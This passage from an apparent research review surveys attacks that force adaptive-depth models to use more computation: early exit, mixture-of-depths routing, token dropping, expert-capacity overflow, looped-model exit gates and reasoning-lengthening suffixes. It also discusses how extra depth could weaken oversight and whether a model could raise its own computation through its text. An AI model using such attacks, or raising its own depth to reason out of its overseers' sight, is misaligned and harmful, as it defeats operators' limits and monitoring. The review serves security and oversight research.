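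Chen and colleagues had better results. They retrained on equal numbers of clean and attack texts, then reset the stopping thresholds to restore the original speed. The undefended models in this test normally ran 2.25 times faster than at full depth, and SAME cut that to 1.18 times. After training on texts from ordinary TextFooler, the models kept a speedup of 1.58 under attack. Training on SAME's own texts raised this to an average of 1.78, mostly because one PABEE model kept nearly all of its speed. The two teams used different tasks, attacks and training procedures, so it's hard to say why their results differ so much.

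Coalson and colleagues had more success repairing the text before the classifier read it. They gave ChatGPT 50 altered texts from each of two tasks and asked, "Can you fix all of these?" On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PastFuture's average exit fell from layer 11.5 to 7.5, and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. On QQP, the average exit fell from layer 9.6 to 7.1, and accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. The grammar checker Grammarly barely changed the exits.

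Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that such a repair takes longer than running the classifier itself, so it doesn't help if the aim is speed. It could still make sense as a safety measure to limit how many layers the model uses. But the texts in this test came from an attack that wasn't designed to withstand the repair. An attacker who knew about it could search for texts that still slow the model down after ChatGPT has rewritten them.

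### How reliably can an attacker reach full depth?

When the attacker has the model's weights, SAME's success varies widely. The share of texts that used at least 11 of the 12 layers ranged from 100% in the easiest case to 12.5% in the hardest, even with the better version of the attack. A 12.5% success rate may still be enough to defeat a safety limit, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, ten different texts would give about a 74% chance that at least one used 11 or more layers.

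An attacker who only wants to make the model run at full depth may not need a special search, and could instead send it a few difficult sentences. In one setting that Chen and colleagues tested, 28% of ordinary QNLI texts and 61% of texts from another task already used at least 11 of DeeBERT's layers. The attacks matter more to someone who needs a particular text, or wants nearly every text, to use that many layers.

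### From one stop per text to one stop per token

All of these experiments used classifiers, which exit once per text. A chat model with early exits does so once for each token it writes, so a prompt would have to prevent an early exit at hundreds of tokens to keep the model at full depth throughout an answer. Many of those tokens, such as the last word of a common phrase, would be easy to predict regardless of the prompt.

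Forcing full depth on a few tokens should be much easier. A classifier has low confidence when it can't determine the right label, but a language model can also have low confidence because many continuations are equally good. If a user asks for a random number, a well-trained model should spread its probability over many digits, even at the last layer. Schuster and colleagues' exit rule based on the gap between the two highest probabilities would then probably make the model run every layer, even without crafted text. Nobody seems to have tested this as an attack.

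Chen and colleagues left text generation to future work in 2023, and attacks on early-exit text generators still appear to be untested. The catalogue of attacks that Gu and colleagues published in September 2026 includes no text generator with early exits. Many of its attacks on text generators make the model write more tokens instead of running more layers for each token. The 2023 results make an attack on early-exit text generators plausible, but they don't provide an estimate of its success rate.

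Some early-exit designs have no stopping rule for an attacker to defeat. The Balcony models that Najmuldeen and Mousavi tested, for example, had fixed exits. Meta's LayerSkip can draft several tokens with the early layers and then check them with the remaining ones. In that mode, every token in the final text has been through a full-depth check, so there is no depth limit to break. The attack would matter most for models like the one from Schuster and colleagues, which choose a depth for each token and accept the early answer.

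## Can mixture-of-depths and token-dropping models be forced to compute more?

An input cannot raise the total computation of a mixture-of-depths model if each block processes a fixed number of tokens. It can still change which tokens are processed, and a single token can go through every block. During text generation, the model usually selects tokens with a threshold instead of a fixed number, so an input can raise the total too. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a mixture-of-depths language model. The closest tests are on image models that drop unimportant parts of a picture, where attackers who had the models' weights cancelled 40% to 100% of the computation savings.

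### How tokens compete for slots

A block is an attention layer together with the feed-forward layer that follows it. In a mixture-of-depths model, a block with a router accepts a fixed number of tokens, called its capacity. Raposo and colleagues trained on texts of 2,048 tokens and got the best results with a capacity of 12.5%, so each routed block processes exactly 256 tokens. It handles a text as follows:

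1. The router multiplies each token's hidden state by a learned list of weights and adds up the products, which gives the token a score.
2. The program picks the 256 tokens with the highest scores.
3. These tokens go through the block, where they can attend only to one another. The program multiplies the block's output for each token by the token's score and adds the result to its old state.
4. The other 1,792 tokens skip the block and keep their old states.

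In symbols, a token with state x and score r leaves the block as

x + r × f(x, the other selected tokens) if r is among the 256 highest scores, and x otherwise,

where f is the block's computation. Multiplying by r makes the score affect the model's prediction, so ordinary training can improve the router.

Suppose a block can process two of four tokens, and their scores are 1.4, 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3. The block processes the first and third. If an attacker rewords the text so that the second token scores 1.1, it replaces the third, but the block still processes two tokens. Likewise, no rewording can make the larger block process a 257th token.

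The router's choices depend on the content of the text. *What Do Mixture-of-Depth Routers Learn?* reports that when routers were added to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a token's part of speech was correlated with whether it skipped a layer. Different layers often treated the same part of speech differently, so a word processed at one layer may be skipped at the next.

Suppose a model has 32 blocks and every other block has a router with a capacity of 12.5%. The average token goes through 16 + 16 × 0.125 = 18 blocks, but a single token can go through anywhere from 16 to 32. Raposo and colleagues saw tokens in ordinary text that went through every block. In a preliminary analysis, tokens that went through more blocks tended to have less certain next-token predictions. As with early exit, an attacker could therefore start by looking for text that is hard to predict.

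### Why the limit weakens during generation

Ranking tokens requires the whole text, but during generation the model has only the text so far. A token that would get a slot now might lose it to later tokens, and the model can't generate those until it has processed the current one.

Raposo and colleagues tried two solutions. One adds a training penalty that pushes the router's output, converted to a number between 0 and 1, above 0.5 for tokens that the ranking selects and below 0.5 for the rest. The other trains a small separate network to predict whether the ranking would select a token. Both allow the model to route each new token without using later ones. The predictions soon reached 97% accuracy and eventually 99%, and the models wrote almost as well as with the ranking. Always predicting "skip" would be 87.5% accurate, so 97% is less impressive than it sounds. Even at 99%, each routed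 block would treat about 20 of 2,048 tokens differently from the ranking.

A threshold also turns the capacity from a fixed limit into an average that holds only for text similar to the training data. On ordinary text, about one token in eight scores above 0.5, because training taught the router to imitate a ranking that selects one in eight. But nothing in the rule prevents more tokens from passing. If half the tokens in a crafted text passed, each routed block would process 1,024 tokens instead of 256, and the average token in the 32-block model would go through 24 blocks instead of 18. If every token passed, the average would be 32.

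A program could restore the limit by counting the tokens that enter a block and admitting no more after the 256th. An attacker might then fill the 256 slots early in the text, forcing later tokens to skip the block even if skipping it made the output worse.

### Choosing a number of passes for each token

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied similar routing to looped models in *Mixture-of-Recursions*. Their model has one shared group of layers, and a router sets how many times each token goes through it, up to a maximum such as three. They tested two versions of the router.

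In the expert-choice version, the model ranks the tokens before each pass and lets a fixed share continue. A token that drops out can't return. With three passes, the first processes all the tokens, the second two thirds and the third one third. For a 900-token text, the passes process 900, 600 and 300 tokens, an average of two passes per token. A third of the tokens get all three passes whatever the text, so an attacker can influence only which tokens those are.

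In the token-choice version, the router decides once, near the start, how many passes each token will get. Training encourages it to use one, two and three passes equally often, so the average is again about two. But nothing enforces this balance on a given text. A text that got three passes for every token would raise the total from 1,800 to 2,700, which is the maximum because no token can get more than three.

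Neither the expert-choice version nor the token-choice version enforces a limit on total compute while the model is generating text. The expert-choice version has the same problem with later tokens as mixture of depths, and needs a similar predictor or training penalty. The token-choice version avoids that problem but never has a fixed total. It may also be easier to attack, because the attacker needs to change only one decision per token. Exit gates, which determine when other looped models stop, raise a similar problem.

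### Attacks on image models that drop tokens

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats each one as a token. A standard picture gives 196 of these, and the model adds one more, the class token, from which it reads its answer. Many squares show only sky or wall, so designers have found ways to drop them partway through. Attackers have tested three of these designs:

- A-ViT gives each token a halting score at every block and drops the token once its scores add up to nearly 1, much like the halting unit that Graves designed.
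- AdaViT uses a small decision network at each block to choose which tokens, attention heads and layers to run.
- ATS scores each token mainly by how much attention the class token pays to it, then samples tokens according to their scores.

ATS keeps more tokens when their scores are more even. Suppose there are four tokens. ATS lays their scores end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and keeps the tokens at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the first token has a score of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, all four points land on the first token, so ATS drops the rest. If each token has a score of 0.25, each point lands on a different token, so ATS keeps all four. An attacker can therefore increase the computation by making the scores more equal.

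Both of the main attacks need the model's weights. *SlowFormer* (Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues) trained a single square patch that covers 8% of a picture and slows the model on any picture. For A-ViT and AdaViT, the paper reversed the part of the training objective that rewards saving computation. *DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) instead made faint changes to every pixel, usually calculated separately for each picture and designed to preserve the model's original answer.

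*Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compared the two attacks by attack success, the share of the computational saving that an attack cancels. The earlier tests of ILFO used the same measure. The table gives billions of operations per picture for models of the same size, with attack success in brackets. Without token dropping, each model would use 4.60 billion operations.

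| Design | No attack | SlowFormer, one patch for all pictures | DeSparsify, changes made for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.70 | 4.60 (100%) | 4.60 (100%) |
| ATS | 3.10 | 4.00 (60%) | 4.20 (73%) |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.20 (40%) | 3.27 (43%) |

The attack on ATS by Yehezkel and colleagues raised the number of operations from 3.09 to 4.20 billion, an increase of 36%. They write that the attack increases the number of operations by 74%, but that is the share of ATS's saving that it cancels.

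The increase can be much larger when a model normally drops nearly all its tokens. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small, simple images, a small A-ViT model dropped most tokens by the second layer. SlowFormer's patch raised the model's computation more than fivefold, from 0.11 to 0.58 billion operations, and the average token went through about five layers instead of one. Attack success was still only 41%, because the model uses 1.26 billion operations when it drops no tokens.

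An attacker can slow these models without greatly reducing their accuracy. SlowFormer's standard patch cut the accuracy of the A-ViT model in the table from 78.8% to 2.3%. But another SlowFormer patch, trained for a smaller A-ViT model to preserve accuracy as well, cancelled 92% of the compute saving and lowered accuracy only from 71.4% to 68.5%. DeSparsify's per-picture changes lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

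The amount of computation a model normally uses on a picture doesn't reliably predict how much an attacker can make it use. In the ATS tests, pictures that normally needed about 2.7 billion operations needed 4.2 billion under attack, while those that normally needed 3.3 billion rose only to 3.9 billion.

AdaViT resisted the attacks best, apparently because some of its blocks are almost impossible to switch on. Its decision networks used no tokens in blocks 4, 10 and 12 on ordinary pictures, and DeSparsify couldn't change that. Even when Navaneet and colleagues covered the entire picture with a patch, AdaViT used 4.18 billion operations, below the 4.60 billion its design allows. Its real maximum may therefore be lower than the design maximum, although a better attack might push it above 4.18 billion.

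Attackers do worse when they don't know which design they face, because changes made for one design mostly had little effect on the others. But when Yehezkel and colleagues trained the changes against all three designs at once, the changes cancelled 50% of the saving in ATS, 38% in AdaViT and 93% in A-ViT. The attacker still needed the weights, but didn't need to know which of the three designs was running.

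The effect on real hardware is less clear. Yehezkel and colleagues measured it only for ATS, because the other two designs set dropped tokens to zero instead of removing them, which saves almost nothing on a graphics processor. Under attack, ATS used 72% more energy than normal, and about 52% more than the same model without token dropping. But the time per picture rose only from 12.8 to 13.8 milliseconds, so a company that watched only response times could easily miss the attack.

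Yehezkel and colleagues also tried limiting the number of tokens in each block to that block's average on ordinary images. This cut ATS's computation under attack from 4.20 to 3.17 billion operations, close to the normal 3.09 billion. It worked less well on A-ViT, which still used 3.95 billion. Such a limit resembles the capacity of a mixture-of-depths block and has the same weakness, since an attacker can still influence which tokens the block processes.

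### Shared capacity in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model splits part of a layer into separate networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Attacks on this routing don't add depth, because every token still goes through every layer, but they show what can go wrong when tokens compete for limited capacity.

In some of these models, each expert accepts only a certain number of tokens from a batch, which is a group of prompts processed together. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that one user's tokens can then push out another's. They used Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Their batch had eight prompts of 12 tokens each, so an even split would give each expert 96 × 2 / 8 = 24 tokens. They set the limit at 38 tokens per expert.

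The victim's prompt asked for 1 + 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven prompts. In each round, a random search replaced up to 35 of the attacker's 84 tokens and kept the changes if they narrowed the correct answer's lead over the next most likely answer. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, so the victim's token that should have gone there skipped it. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

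The test was deliberately set up to favour the attacker. Mixtral normally has no such limit, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one, and the attacker chose the order of the batch. The attack failed when the victim's prompt came first or when the limit was 48 tokens or more.

The mixture-of-depths design from Raposo and colleagues ranks tokens within a single text, so one user's prompt can't take another user's slots. But one prompt often contains text from several parties. For example, an assistant that summarises a web page reads it together with safety instructions from the assistant's developer. If the program ranks the whole prompt, a page written to get high router scores could take slots from those instructions, and the model would process the instructions less thoroughly. Nobody seems to have tested this attack. If the router instead selected every token that scored above a fixed threshold,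 tokens wouldn't compete for slots, so the page couldn't displace the instructions.

Competition between users can also leak information. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attack on models in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens, a kind of ranking that mixture of depths adopted. An attacker who sent carefully designed prompts in the same batch as a victim's could recover the victim's entire prompt.

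The best evidence about thresholds comes from mixture-of-experts models that don't limit each expert's share of tokens at inference. *RepetitionCurse* reports that prompts unlike the training data can send every token to the same few experts, which overloads some processors and leaves others idle. These models balance their experts well enough on ordinary text, but nothing enforces the balance on unusual text. A mixture-of-depths model with a threshold and a token-choice Mixture-of-Recursions model also rely on learned balance, so both would probably depart from their usual average compute on some prompts.

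An attacker who can alter the router doesn't need a special prompt. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* that a few experts are unusually active when a model produces the token that ends its answer. Switching off an average of fewer than four of these experts made answers about 60 times longer, and most ran to the limit of 1,024 tokens. To do this to a deployed model, the attacker would rent time on the same machine and use Rowhammer, which flips stored bits by repeatedly reading nearby memory. The damage to the router would then affect every later user.

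This attack makes the model write more tokens without running more layers for each one, so it doesn't give the model more room for hidden reasoning. The program's cap on answer length still held, which shows the value of limits outside the network. Flipped bits in a mixture-of-depths router might send every token into every block if the program selected tokens whose scores passed a threshold. If it selected the 256 highest-scoring tokens instead, the number processed would stay the same.

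### What would an attack on a mixture-of-depths language model gain?

Gu and colleagues include early-exit networks, token-dropping vision transformers, language models that skim their input and mixture-of-experts routers in their list of designs that decide while running how much to compute, but they do not include mixture of depths. The lack of a published attack on it is only weak evidence of safety, since few people may have tried.

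An attacker with the weights could very probably change which tokens a mixture-of-depths router selects. Goyal and colleagues argue that any design is open to attack if its computation depends on smooth signals calculated from the input, and a router score is such a signal. Yehezkel and colleagues concluded that token-dropping models resist attack better when the decision involves more parameters, since AdaViT's decision networks did better than A-ViT's single number per token. A mixture-of-depths router is very simple and closer to A-ViT's method, although three designs are too few to establish a rule.

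Some designers have removed the router's parameters. Gadhikar and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing*, select tokens using the previous layer's attention, which is close to the signal that both attacks manipulated in ATS. Whether this makes a model safer is unclear. ATS lost the least of the three designs when Yehezkel and colleagues applied the same changes to every picture, but it lost more than AdaViT when they tailored the changes to each picture. If the model still selects a fixed number of tokens, equalizing attention would also change only which tokens it selects, not how many.

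The image results can't be used to estimate a success rate for language models, because text is harder to alter than a picture. To reach full depth in the 32-block example, one token would have to outscore enough other tokens to be selected at 16 separate routers, and some of those blocks might be as hard to activate as AdaViT's unused ones. If the routers used a threshold instead, the token would only need to score above 0.5 at each of them, regardless of the other tokens' scores.

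For oversight, though, forcing one token through every block may gain the attacker very little, because a chain of computation can pass through all 32 of the model's blocks by moving between tokens. Every token goes through the 16 blocks without routers, where it can read from any earlier token. One token can therefore go through block 2, and a later token can pick up its result in block 3 and carry it through block 4, and so on to the top. With 256 tokens in each routed block, ordinary text probably contains many such chains. Opaque serial depth counts the longest chain across all tokens, so by that measure the model is about as deep as an ordinary 32-block transformer even when nobody attacks it.

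Raposo and colleagues found that adding layers was a better use of spare computation than widening existing ones. A mixture-of-depths model may therefore have more layers than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation. Anyone who judged its capacity for silent reasoning by its average computation per token would underestimate it, even without an attacker.

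## Can a looped language model be pushed to its maximum number of loops?

A looped language model can probably be pushed to its maximum number of loops, although nobody appears to have published an attack that does it. A looped model's internal states determine when it stops, and those states depend on the input. Ordinary text already takes some models close to the maximum, and Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token. But the maximum is a hard cap, so no input can push a model past it.

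### How Ouro's exit gate works

After each loop, Ouro's exit gate computes a weighted sum of the values in a token's hidden state and converts it to an exit probability. This is the chance of stopping at that loop if the token hasn't stopped already. The program doesn't stop at random, though. It keeps a running total, which is the probability of having stopped by now, and ends at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold. After n loops, the total is

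1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

where each λ is the exit probability at one loop. Zhu and colleagues set the total at the last loop to 1, so the model always stops there.

Suppose the exit probabilities for the first three loops are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The total is 0.30 after the first loop. The second loop adds half of the remaining 0.70, which makes 0.65, and the third adds 70% of the remaining 0.35, which makes 0.895. With a threshold of 0.8, the model stops at loop three. If the gate gives 0.05 every time, the total is only 0.14 after three loops, so the model runs all four.

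An attacker could succeed with probabilities above 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, any input that keeps all three probabilities at 0.41 or below makes the model run to loop four. With a threshold of 0.5, the limit is about 0.2.

Without a countermeasure, training pushes the gate towards the maximum number of loops. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight. Those loops then receive more of the training signal, improve further and get still more weight. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability across the loops.

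They also describe a second stage of training, which freezes the language model and teaches the gate whether each extra loop was worthwhile. The target probability of continuing is

σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

where I is the drop in prediction error from the extra loop, or zero if the error rose, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A drop of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. No drop at all still gives 0.44, so a gate that learned these targets exactly would never stop with a probability above about 0.56 at a single loop. That isn't far above the 0.41 that keeps the model running at a threshold of 0.8.

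### Stopping when the output settles

Huginn can decide when to stop looping without a trained gate. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, designed the model so that its internal state settles. The state starts as random numbers, and the program feeds the processed prompt back in at every loop, which encourages the state to reach the same point wherever it started. The program can therefore compare each loop's output with the previous one and stop when the difference falls below a small threshold. If the differences are 0.40, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.02 and the threshold is 0.03, it stops at the fourth comparison.

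Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's hidden states can "orbit" instead of settling when a prompt requires numerical reasoning. With an exit rule that compares hidden states, the model might then run for the maximum number of loops on ordinary arithmetic. A rule that compares outputs could still stop it sooner, provided the output stays the same while the state orbits.

The output scores can also keep changing after the answer is fixed. Suppose answer A leads answer B by 2 points, and further loops extend the lead to 5. The lead has changed by 3 points, more than its original size, so a test based only on the size of the change can't rule out that B has overtaken A. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, measured the resulting delay by applying such tests with the final scores already known, using 32 questions from each of two benchmarks. In Huginn,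 run for 32 loops, the size-based test confirmed the answer about 7 to 10 loops later than an exact test of whether the answer would hold. An attacker might exploit this delay by keeping the scores moving without changing the answer.

### What happens on ordinary text?

Ouro's gate varies depth much less than its purpose suggests. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found that most tokens across their benchmarks exited at loop two or three, depending on the threshold, and virtually none at loop one. A token usually exited at the same loop as the token before it. In the Thinking versions at a threshold of 0.3, essentially all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated tokens exited at loop two.

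Training rewards the gate for spreading probability across loops. Mishra and colleagues argue that because this reward applies to each token separately, the gate can't commit to one loop count for either easy or hard tokens. They instead apply the reward to the gate's average probabilities over a batch of training text, so the gate can stop confidently at loop one for one token and at loop four for another. This should save more computation, but it also makes the number of loops depend more on the content, which could give an attacker more influence.

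Early exit saves no computation in the released code. As in other early-exit models, a token that stopped early would leave gaps in the KV cache. The code avoids this by running all four loops and using the gate only to choose which loop's prediction to output. An assessor therefore has to assume full depth for every token, even without an attack.

Mishra and colleagues made tokens that exit early actually skip their remaining loops, by letting later tokens read the stopped token's last available keys and values. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks for Ouro-1.4B and six for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. In the rows that use the gate, the prompt still gets four loops, and the mean covers only generated tokens.

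| Setting | Ouro-1.4B, mean loops | Ouro-1.4B, score | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, mean loops | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always two loops | 2.00 | 35.8% | 2.00 | 48.9% |
| Gate, threshold 0.3 | 2.39 | 59.5% | 2.24 | 58.4% |
| Always three loops | 3.00 | 60.5% | 3.00 | 61.8% |
| Gate, threshold 0.5 | 3.05 | 62.9% | 2.83 | 62.3% |
| Always four loops | 4.00 | 64.2% | 4.00 | 62.1% |

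Most of the benefit comes by the third loop. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.4% at two loops to 66.7% at three and 67.5% at four. The fourth loop must have changed at least 0.7% of the answers, and the third and fourth together at least 7%. The true shares are higher, because some right answers also become wrong.

Actually skipping loops can also break a model. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) added Ouro's gate to looped versions of Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of a KV cache. When a token skipped a loop, that loop's summary missed the token, and the model's predictions became much worse. After further training with these gaps, the model ran only about half its loops with little loss in quality. Forcing that model to run every loop would roughly double its looped computation.

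### Are learned gates better than simple rules?

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compared Ouro's gate with simple rules based on confidence or convergence. It tested two Ouro models on six benchmarks, choosing each threshold on one set of questions and measuring the results on another. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three, but many of the differences were small.

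In these tests, the gate's mean depth ranged from 2.49 to 3.94 loops, depending on the model and the benchmark. The highest mean was for Ouro-1.4B on HellaSwag, with no attacker involved. Since the maximum was four loops, at least 94% of exits in that test must have come at loop four.

Popescu and colleagues attribute the gate's limitations to its use for two purposes. Its exit probabilities determine when the model stops, but during training they also set how much each loop's errors count, so the gate affects the states it is later used to evaluate. They tested this with small models that solve arithmetic problems in up to six loops. A model trained with a fixed weight on each loop's errors, and stopped by a confidence rule, reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.38 loops. A model trained jointly with a simple gate needed 2.80 loops. When they froze each kind of model and fitted a new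 gate, the new gate worked well on models trained with fixed weights but gave no improvement on jointly trained ones.

A confidence rule may be no harder to attack, though a designer might reasonably prefer one for a looped model. Attackers have already defeated such rules in image and text classifiers. Popescu and colleagues found that arithmetic problems harder than those in training kept their models uncertain for longer and made the states settle more slowly. An attacker could therefore start with unfamiliar, difficult text.

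### The closest tested attack

The closest thing to an attack on a convergence rule targets neural ordinary differential equations. In these models, a network computes how fast the hidden state is changing, and a numerical solver uses that rate to compute the state from a start time to an end time. An adaptive solver estimates its error at each step and retries with a shorter step if the error is too large, so a state that changes abruptly takes more steps than one that changes smoothly.

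In *AntiNODE*, Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023) generated inputs that make the solver do more work. They tested two datasets and three solvers, and reported that efficiency fell by up to 335%. Efficiency can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure presumably means that the solver did up to 335% more work, or 4.35 times the normal amount. The inputs also worked on solvers and networks other than the ones they were made for, so an attacker may not need the target's weights.

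A convergence rule may fail in the same way because it also lets the model keep computing until some measure of the changing state falls below a threshold. The input affects that measure, and an attacker with the weights can calculate how. An input that kept Huginn's output changing by slightly more than the threshold on each loop would make the model run to its maximum number of loops.

The analogy is weak in several respects. An adaptive solver covers a fixed stretch of time, taking smaller steps when change is rapid, whereas Huginn repeats the same step until its output changes little. A brief burst of rapid change adds work for the solver, but it wouldn't delay Huginn much if the output then settled. Geiping and colleagues designed Huginn to settle from any starting state, which may make it resistant to such an attack. Haque and colleagues presented their attack at a computer-vision workshop,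 where inputs are usually images, which are easier to alter than text.

The possible increase is also smaller in Ouro, where going from an average of 2.39 loops to four is a rise of 67%. Schwethelm and colleagues found that early exit let a server produce 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens with Ouro and 1.30 to 1.37 times as many with Huginn, which they capped at 16 loops. An attack that forced every token to the maximum would cancel those gains. It could require more extra computation and memory on a model with a higher cap, since each extra loop is another full pass through the shared layers and, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, usually needs its own cache memory.

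Ouro may be easier to verify than an adaptive solver because each token has only four possible depths. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) had to restrict a solver to a fixed set of step sizes to get a finite number of possible paths, which made it easier to verify how the network behaves on altered inputs. Verifying Ouro's gate for every prompt a user might write would still be very hard.

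### Has anyone attacked a looped model's gate?

No direct attack on the stopping rule of a looped language model appears to exist. Wang, Qi and colleagues came closest with their jailbreaks for Ouro. They made 48 sets of attack prompts, but each targeted a fixed number of loops and aimed for a harmful answer, so none tried to influence the exit gate. Gu and colleagues write of adaptive models in general that "each decision point is an attack target", and an exit gate is such a point. There may be no attack yet only because these models are so new.

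A few measurements would show whether the weakness is real:

- **Exits at the cap:** the share of tokens that reach the last loop at the threshold in use, for ordinary text, hard problems and text unlike the training data.
- **Effect of crafted text:** how much more an adversarial change raises that share than a random change of the same size.
- **Persistence:** whether the extra loops continue while the model writes its answer, and whether the answer stays correct.
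- **Added ability:** how much better the model does at the cap than at its usual depth when it has to answer without writing any steps.

The first and last of these need no attack, so a developer could report them now. If a model already reaches the cap on many ordinary tokens, an attack would add little compute.

### What can a model do with extra loops?

Forcing more loops weakens oversight only if the model can use them for hidden reasoning. Huginn seems to gain little from them. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on school maths problems without letting it write any steps. Its accuracy was 3.11% at four loops, 4.93% at 32, 4.70% at 64 and 4.62% at 256. When it could write out its reasoning at 64 loops, its accuracy was 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking.

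Lu and colleagues also looked for hidden reasoning steps inside the loops. A model that solves 2 × 3 + 1 in stages should favour 6 first and 7 later. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the early loops, with 7 ahead of 6. They caution that Huginn could still be reasoning in a form their tools can't detect.

Small models trained to calculate without writing out steps do much better. Zhu and colleagues trained models to solve nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations this way. On the longest expressions, a two-layer model scored 7.5% when it ran once and 78.0% when it looped six times. An ordinary twelve-layer model scored 34.8%. On a similar task, Yu and colleagues got 99.35% with four Mamba layers looped six times and 37.45% with 24 layers without looping. These models were trained on the task they were tested on, but the results show that loops can replace written steps. Huginn's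 poor score may therefore reflect its training more than a limit of the design.

Running a model for more loops than it used in training has mixed effects. Huginn's accuracy stays flat, and 64 loops isn't far outside its training range. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random for each training step, with an average of about 32. Their formula implies that roughly one step in twenty used more than 64 loops and almost none used 256.

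Ouro performs worse when it runs more than its usual four loops. The table shows its accuracy on MMLU, OlympiadBench (a collection of maths and science problems) and the 2025 AIME (an American maths competition).

| Model and test | 2 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | 60.4% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 59.7% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
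| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 68.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 40.7% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 46.0% | 24.3% |

Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops but reduced this to four when training became unstable. Extra loops may degrade the larger model's performance more because it has 48 layers, twice as many as the smaller one, so each extra loop takes it further beyond the depth it was trained for.

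An operator who caps Ouro at four loops therefore loses almost no accuracy. A higher cap could make the model harder to oversee, as Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang found on some tasks at eight loops.

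## Can a model raise its own computation through the text it writes?

A model can raise its total computation by writing more text, and attackers have already made reasoning models do this. In principle, its text could also raise the number of layers or loops it runs for each token, because that text becomes part of the input to its stopping rule. Nobody appears to have shown a model choosing its words in a way that does this. Training can raise this number more directly, by changing the stopping rule.

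### From a written token to the stopping rule

Each token a model writes becomes input to the next forward pass, and later tokens can attend to it. The model's own text therefore helps determine the hidden states that an exit gate uses, just as an attacker's prompt does. It also affects exit rules based on confidence. Suppose an early-exit model skips its remaining layers once its top probability reaches 0.9. After writing "The capital of France is", it will probably reach that threshold at an early layer. After writing "One city in France is", it may run every layer because many continuations are reasonable.

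The layers could also change the amount of computation without any change in wording. They compute the state that the gate uses, so different weights could make the gate stop sooner or later on the same text. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) describes Ouro's gate as a single linear layer, so moving the state in one direction is enough to lower the exit probability.

A model can write more tokens, run more loops per token, or reason in ways the text doesn't show, and these are separate effects. If depth is fixed, writing ten times as many tokens doesn't change the number of layers the model runs for each one. Running four loops instead of two may only raise the probability of the token that was already most likely, without adding any hidden reasoning.

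### Attacks that lengthen the answer

Attackers can make a model write more because the model's own output determines when it stops. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) added ten tokens to the end of maths questions. They chose the tokens with GCG, the white-box search that also produced the jailbreaks for Llama and Ouro. The search looked for tokens that would make a long sample answer more likely, encourage words that start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and discourage the markers that end the reasoning and the answer.

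They attacked two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, using 50 questions from each of two collections.

| Model | Questions | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B version | GSM8K | 574 | 1,914 | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 8B version | ORCA | 344 | 1,575 | 82% | 80% |
| Qwen 7B version | GSM8K | 169 | 1,531 | 82% | 88% |
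| Qwen 7B version | ORCA | 379 | 1,459 | 86% | 88% |

The attacker supplies only ten tokens, and the model's own text then leads it to keep writing. Once the model has written "Wait", that word is part of its input and makes another round of checking more likely. On GSM8K, the Llama version used 2.7 times as much energy and took 55 seconds per question instead of 22.

The attack partly transferred to models whose weights Si and colleagues didn't use. Tokens chosen for the Qwen version lengthened OpenAI o3-mini's output by an average of 596 tokens and the full DeepSeek-R1's by 260, but tokens chosen for the Llama version shortened DeepSeek-R1's output by 87.

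A later attack, *ReasoningBomb* (2026), produced outputs averaging about 17,000 to 19,000 tokens, more than six times the average for ordinary questions. But difficult questions also produce long outputs. Problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, produced an average of 12,338 reasoning tokens, and the attack's best result was only 1.56 times that.

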